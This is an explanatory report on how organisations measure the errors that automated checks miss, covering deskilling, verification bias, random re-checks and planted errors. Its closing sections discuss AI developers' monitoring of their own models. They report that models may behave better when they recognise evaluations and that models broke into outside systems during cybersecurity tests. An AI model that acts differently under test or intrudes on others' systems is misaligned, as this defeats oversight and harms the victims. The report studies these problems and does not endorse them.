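| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest after seeing its estimate | 74.9% |

Once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the others made almost no difference. Dividing the cases this way took 55% less of people's time than having them decide every case after seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still decide some cases, but far fewer, and that the result would be barely more accurate than using the AI alone.

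The cut-offs of 33% and 69% wouldn't suit most of the checks in earlier sections. In the experiment, every mistake counted equally and about a third of the statements were false. If only 1% of items are defective, software that passes everything is right 99% of the time but misses every defect. An organisation would need to set its cut-offs according to the damage each kind of mistake does.

Participants also learned the correct answer after every statement, which probably helped keep them attentive, whereas a code reviewer may never hear about a missed bug. The typical participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, so the experiment can't show how much effort people would make after a year.

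### Colonoscopies without AI, after AI

Skill loss takes longer to appear, so researchers have to study people at work over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without this software before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

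But this was an observational study, and the patients being compared may have differed. Once a clinic has the software, doctors may use it for patients they are more worried about, so those they examine without it may have fewer adenomas. The clinics may also have become busier. Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they may have kept their skill but searched less carefully with the software off, because they were used to having it point things out. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study which found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such software.

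Pedersen's trial followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth, but not always an adenoma).

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

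Neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software, but less so for one that keeps using it and has occasional outages.

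The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a serious loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń found. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and so had little reason to lose skill.

AI may help beginners learn by showing them growths they would have overlooked. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software went on to perform better colonoscopies, but it evaluated only six doctors. On the current evidence, routine use of AI might make doctors worse at finding growths without it, but it's unclear how often this happens, how long it lasts, and how much of the decline is due to lost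 skill.

### Why a better tool can leave weaker checkers

The cost comparison in the section on economic models treated a person's detection rate as fixed. Gan and Gan let it depend on how much practice and training the person's organisation pays for.

They measure how well people or tools tell faulty items from sound ones with the sensitivity index, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime":

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

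The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is –1.645. A reviewer who detects 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items therefore has a *d′* of 1.645.

The square of *d′* measures the precision of the evidence. If the person and the tool supply independent evidence, their precisions add up:

*d′² = what an untrained person notices + trained skill + what the tool contributes*

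The reviewer above has a *d′²* of 2.71. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an untrained person would have 0.25, so the other 2.46 comes from skill. A tool that contributes 6.25 raises the total to 8.96, so *d′* is 2.99. At the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer and the tool together detect 91% of errors.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. The next table applies the formula to the same reviewer before and after training that adds one unit of skill.

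| | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% | 61% |
| Weak tool (contributes 2.25) | 72% | 79% |
| Strong tool (contributes 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The training costs the same in every row, but it achieves almost nothing while the strong tool is working. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore pay for less training and practice as its tool improves. Its people will gradually lose skill and be less prepared when the tool eventually fails.

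Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their tools. Each tool has been working for a long time when it fails.

| | Weak tool | Medium tool | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Detection while the tool works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

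These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the inputs, including a 15% loss of skill per period, to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real workplace. People with no training would detect 12.6% of errors in this simulation, so the organisation with the strong tool has kept very little skill.

The organisations in the table bear all the harm from missed errors, so the result doesn't depend on shifting losses onto other people. Their managers correctly expect staff to lose skill, but let it happen because maintaining the skill costs more than it is worth on average. Making organisations liable for all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to preserve a strong human fallback. Liability still matters, because with the medium tool, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors when the tool first fails, compared with 23% for one that bears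 only 30% of the harm.

Over a long period, the organisation with the strong tool still misses fewer errors on average, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak tool. But the strong tool is down a fifth of the time, and more than 90% of the organisation's misses happen then. This concentration may be acceptable for typing mistakes in help pages. It is much worse if an attacker can wait for an outage, or if a few bad days could ruin the organisation.

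An organisation can guard against this by setting a minimum detection rate for outages. In the simulation, keeping people able to detect at least half of the errors would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong tool, and would add nothing for the other two. An organisation could also tell reviewers to flag more items during an outage. If they wrongly flagged 20% of sound items instead of 5%, their initial detection rate would rise from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

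### When the result does not hold

The argument depends on a better tool making extra human skill less valuable while the tool works. In the model, this is always true if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound items. Under a stricter limit, reviewers must be so sure before flagging an item that a little extra evidence rarely changes their decision. A better tool can then make skill more valuable, because it brings reviewers close enough to certainty that their own evidence can decide the matter. But if the tool and an untrained person together detect at least half of the errors, a better tool makes skill less valuable even under a strict limit.

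Some tools don't fit the formula. A scanner might list suspicious code that only an expert can interpret. A better scanner then makes the expert more useful. Adding the precisions is also valid only if the person's evidence is independent of the tool's. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' evidence overlapped heavily with the AI's, so the formula would overstate how well they could do together.

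The result also depends on people losing skill when they practise less. If they lose it slowly, or if cheap training replaces the lost practice, a better tool won't necessarily make people a weaker fallback. Gan and Gan cite a research review in which practice on medical simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But simulators may not reproduce the full range of cases people meet at work.

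The simulation also gives every tool the same failure rate, although a better tool may be more reliable. If a tool worked 99.9% of the time, the fallback would matter much less on average, but the organisation would probably have even less reason to maintain it. The model assumes that people know when the tool has failed. If a tool stops detecting a kind of error without anyone noticing, reviewers may go on trusting it. The model leaves out automation bias and reduced effort, which would make such a failure worse.

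Nobody has yet tested the whole argument in a workplace. Gan and Gan propose giving a tool to teams in random order and regularly testing how well they check without it. The tests would have to be large, because one with 100 faulty and 100 sound items could not reliably detect the skill that the medium-tool organisation's reviewers would lose in a single period without practice.

### Why retraining after a failure is too late

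An organisation might plan to retrain its people once the tool fails. Gan and Gan give a simple calculation of how much skill it needs in the meantime. Suppose that it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target, that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts with exactly 1, skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To have a level of 1 at the end of that time, it must start with

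*1 / 0.9³ = 1.372*

or about 37% more skill than it needs on the first day. The exponent is three because the first of the four periods of checking takes place before any skill has been lost.

If the target is to detect half of all errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, a fall in skill to 0.729 of the required level would reduce detection to about 41%. Longer delays are much worse, and if training took 12 periods, the organisation would have to start with 3.2 times the skill it needs. In the simulation, training helps after one period, so the simulated recovery is optimistic for skills that take a long time to learn.

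The organisation needs a smaller reserve if trained people are already due to join, if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if it can bring in outside experts quickly. It may need no reserve if it can safely stop work until the tool is running again, as a software company often can by delaying a release. A hospital can't do this with urgent brain scans.

### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

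Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they are flying within the previous 90 days.

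In a study of 126 airline pilots cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots performed a precise manual approach than total flying experience. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept the physical skills of manual flying better than the mental ones. Measuring recent practice by counting takeoffs and landings may therefore do more to protect the physical skills, which pilots are less likely to lose, than the mental ones.

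A practice policy also needs someone to check that people practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

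Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for other kinds of checking: a minimum amount of work without the tool, regular tests without it, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. In the earlier example, where a person costs $20 per item and the tool $0.20, having people check 2% of items without the tool would add $0.40 to the average cost per item, a small part of the $19.80 saved by replacing them. But if only 1% of items are defective, reviewers may see too few real errors in this practice to maintain their skill.

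## Measuring the errors that nobody checks for any more

Having people check a few items without the tool keeps them in practice and shows what the tool misses. Without such checks, an organisation has few ways to find errors in the items its software passes. In the example from the first section, a scanner flags 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 code changes, and a colleague who reads only the flagged changes confirms 20 of them. The team then knows about 20 errors, all flagged by the scanner. If customers later report five errors that the scanner missed, the team will calculate a detection rate of 80% (20 of 25), although the scanner flagged only half of the 50 errors.

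### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Only a biopsy can settle whether a man has the disease, and doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

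Re-checking a sample of the passed items removes the bias only if the team allows for the fraction it checked. Suppose the team carefully re-checks all 120 changes that the scanner flagged and a random tenth of the 880 that it passed. On average, that tenth will contain 2.5 of the 25 errors the scanner missed.

| | All 1,000 changes | Only the re-checked changes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the scanner flagged | 25 of 50 | 25 of 27.5 |
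| Detection rate | 50% | 91% |
| Sound changes that the scanner flagged | 95 of 950 | 95 of 180.5 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 53% |

The team's figures greatly overstate the share of errors the scanner catches and greatly understate the share of sound code it passes. The team can correct both figures by multiplying its results for the passed changes by ten. A widely used method by Begg and Greenes works on this principle, but it has two weaknesses.

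Arifin and Yusof (2025) explain in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that corrections of this kind usually assume the unverified cases are "missing at random". If reviewers had picked the changes that looked odd to them, multiplying by ten would overstate how many errors the scanner missed. The correction also depends on very few errors. The sample has about a 7% chance of containing none of the 25 missed errors, which would suggest a perfect scanner. If it happened to contain five, the estimated detection rate would be 33%. The PSA paper concludes from simulations that statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual with a good tool.

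Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. It also occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises two studies of how well police officers recognise drug use, because the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation.

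Sometimes researchers can wait to see what happens to the cases they didn't verify. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test for a clot. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether evidence of a clot appeared later. Breast screening programs can similarly track interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen but before the next one is due. But waiting works only for errors that are eventually discovered, and many security holes and laundered payments never are.

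### Why experience may not settle the question

People who work with a machine every day may still not learn how good it is, as De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their example, a doctor uses a machine's advice to decide whether to order biopsies. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right. If the doctor decides against one, nobody finds out, and the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

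The doctor's eventual confidence in the machine depends on how common the disease is. Each correct flag raises that confidence and each false alarm lowers it, but correctly passing a healthy patient does not raise it. Most flags are false alarms when the disease is rare, even if the machine is good, and most are right when the disease is common, even if the machine is poor.

Suppose a good machine detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, while a poor one detects 60% and wrongly flags 10%. A doctor has one of them, doesn't know which, and always follows its advice. De Véricourt and Gurkan's formula implies that if fewer than about 9% of patients have the disease, a doctor with the good machine will eventually become convinced it is the poor one. If more than about 22% have it, a doctor with the poor machine will eventually become convinced it is the good one.

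Doctors who can overrule the machine make different mistakes at the same cut-offs. If the machine is good and the disease is rare, the doctor never stops doubting and keeps overruling the machine from time to time. If the machine is poor and the disease is common, the doctor may reach the right conclusion or settle permanently on the wrong one.

Most of the checks in earlier sections look for errors much rarer than 9%, so the model mainly predicts lasting doubt about good machines. This is consistent with the scanner that looked better than it was, because the model's doctor and a manager can judge a machine on different evidence. Neither sees the errors it misses, but the doctor counts false alarms against it, while a manager who looks only at the share of known errors caught will be too confident.

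In the model, a doctor who ignores the machine's advice when deciding, then compares it with the biopsy results, does learn the truth about the machine. This doctor sends some patients for biopsies whom the machine would have passed, and those biopsies reveal its misses. Gurkan similarly says in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) that people need to learn from machines constantly, "not just selectively".

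### Random re-checks of passed items

The most direct way to measure misses is to draw a random sample of passed items and have people check them. If a share *q* of the passed items contain an error, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

*(1 − q)ⁿ*

When *q* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, the chance of finding no errors is 5%. A team that re-checks 3,000 passed items and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 1,000 passed items contains one. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table assumes that each re-check costs $20.

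| Items re-checked, with no error found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that could remain in a million passed items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $600,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $6 million |

A limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to the share of passed items that contain errors, so the tool could still be missing most errors. If it caught 500 errors and passed a million items, up to 1,000 errors could remain, and its detection rate could be as low as a third.

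How much an error rate matters depends on the harm each error causes. If an error costs $1,000, an upper limit of 1 error in 1,000 items means at most $1 of expected harm per item. If an error costs $1 million, the same limit allows $1,000 per item, and the team would need to re-check 300,000 items without finding an error to bring that down to $10. Random re-checks are therefore good for measuring common, moderately harmful errors but very expensive for measuring rare disasters. A team can get more from the same budget by re-checking more of the items where an error would do the most damage, as long as it calculates the error rate for each group of items separately.

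The people doing the re-checks also miss errors. If they catch 80% of them, 3,000 re-checks that find no errors support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1 in 800. They may catch fewer if they know that the tool has already passed every item, so it helps to mix in items the tool flagged and hide which are which.

### Planted errors

A team can also plant errors and count how many the check catches, which helps when real errors are rare. If a serious kind of error occurs once in 100,000 items, a team would have to examine about ten million items to see 100 of them, but it can plant 100 in an afternoon. If the check catches 90, its detection rate for errors like these is probably between 82% and 95%. The team has to remove the planted errors before they do harm, which is easier with a code change than with a live payment.

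This method measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. At Starling, a few invented customers with names from the sanctions list would have exposed the fault during its last seven months, when the software produced no alerts for individuals. But during the previous five years, when the software was ignoring about 99% of the list, it could have caught every invented customer if the testers had made them all British residents. Testers who share the designers' assumptions will tend to leave out the same cases the designers did.

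Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The code scanner Infer detects 79% of the flaws in a standard artificial set. In a test of six tools, including Infer, on real vulnerabilities, the best tool missed nearly half. Suppose a check catches 90% of planted errors and 45 real ones. The team might conclude that there were 50 real errors and the check missed only five. But if it catches only half of real errors, there were 90 and it missed 45.

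### Estimating misses from two checks

When two checks examine the same items separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how much both missed. Suppose people find 60 errors and a tool finds 50, with 30 in common. The tool found half of the errors that people found. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 errors are half of the total, so there are 100. The two checks found 80 different errors between them, which leaves 20 that neither found. In general,

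*estimated total = errors found by people × errors found by the tool ÷ errors found by both*

With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between about 84 and 116. Correlated errors are a bigger problem. The next table changes only how many errors are found by both people and the tool. There are always 100 errors, of which people find 60 and the tool finds 50.

| Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | Actual number missed by both |
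|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 150 | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 30 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The estimate is right only in the second row, where the checks are independent. As the overlap grows, the estimate falls while the actual number of misses rises. In the last row, the tool finds only errors that people also find, so the formula implies that people have found every error. Such an estimate is usually best treated as a minimum, because errors that are hard for one check are often hard for the other.

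The Spanish breast-screening trial shows how misleading the formula can be. Standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, with 174 in common. The formula gives a total of about 259, only seven more than the two found together. But radiologists made the final decisions in both, from the same images, so their misses were surely correlated. In the Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed about a fifth of the AI group's known cancers after a negative screening result, although many of those may not have been visible at screening.

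An overlap estimate needs full results from both the human check and the tool, so an organisation should make the estimate before it stops the human check. After that, it can make one only for a sample that people still check without seeing the tool's results.

### What organisations measure in practice

Social networks already use random re-checks to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. A platform that sampled purely at random would need to label roughly 300,000 views in each period to have a good chance of telling a prevalence of 0.07% from one of 0.09%.

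Banks commonly use below-the-line testing, in which they lower an alert threshold on past data and have analysts investigate a sample of the extra alerts. If many are suspicious, the threshold was too high. In the earlier example of a bank with 500 laundering accounts, the original rules missed 200 of them. Lowering the threshold produced about 30,000 more alerts, including 100 real cases, or one in 300. A sample of 300 extra alerts would contain one real case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

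The other 100 laundering accounts lie further from the threshold, outside the range this test samples. Below-the-line testing also can't find payments that no rule covers. TD could have tested every threshold it had without learning anything about the 92% of transactions that its software didn't monitor.

Auditors seem to measure less. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms how they manage automated tools, such as software that searches a company's accounts for unusual entries. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six had processes for testing that a tool worked as intended before using it widely, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used a tool, typically for licensing, and only for the more popular tools.

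A tool can pass its tests and still make audits worse, for example if staff stop looking for problems that it doesn't cover. Only two firms stated a tool's limitations on its approval form, though others put them in training material. Most firms retested a tool only when it changed, so they might never retest one that stayed the same, even if companies' accounts changed.

The firms gave their answers in 2024 and said they wanted to develop better monitoring, so practice may have improved. Measuring the effect is hard because false accounts may go undetected for years. The ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* reports that the regulator has since published guidance on generative and agentic AI, the first from any audit regulator.

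### Whether monitoring can rule out a higher risk

AI developers face the same difficulty when they monitor their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The argument relies partly on automated monitoring of how the models behave inside the company. If that monitoring finds few problems, it could be because the models rarely misbehave or because the monitors miss much of the misbehavior.

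METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agrees that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and is not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

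Planted errors are less reliable here, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, saying that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

A check can miss problems because it doesn't cover every case, as happened in one of Anthropic's own searches. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. An AI agent had helped select about 141,000 transcripts to search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this selection left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then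 found a fourth incident.

Anthropic next searched 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence on coverage but weak evidence on the detection rate, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Rechecking a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the software did not send to Claude would help, but even a large sample could easily miss a handful of incidents.

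### Who pays for measurement

For a large organisation, cost is rarely the main obstacle to re-checking. Re-checking a sample of 3,000 items costs $60,000. For a company that handles a million items, that is six cents per item, compared with the $19.80 per item saved by replacing the person in the earlier example. A small company with 10,000 items needs nearly as large a sample, so it would pay about $6 per item. Small companies that use the same tool might do better to share the cost, although their items would have to be similar.

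A bigger obstacle is that the organisation may gain nothing from measuring the tool's errors. In the worked example from the section on economic models, errors do $100 of harm per item if nobody checks. Suppose the organisation bears 10% of the harm. The human check costs it $21 per item, including its share of the harm from missed errors, while a tool that caught nothing would cost it $10.20. It wouldn't bring back the human check even if the tool proved useless, so it has no financial reason to measure the tool. But when everyone's losses are counted, the useless tool costs $100.20 per item and the human check $30, so the measurement could be extremely valuable.

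Knowing about misses can also be expensive. When Starling fixed its sanctions software and screened its customers again, it had about 48,000 alerts to review. BNSF's rail director said the company was deliberately not training its cameras to find a defect that would force trains to slow down. Measuring misses may also create a record that a regulator or an injured customer can use against the organisation. Managers can avoid all this without hiding anything by never ordering the test.

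Regulators can change these incentives by requiring random re-checks and deciding who does them. They also have to choose the right errors to count. The railway waiver's defect limits, for example, cover only track geometry.

Outside experts can measure only what the organisation lets them see, and they may not be free to publish it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. In November, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.
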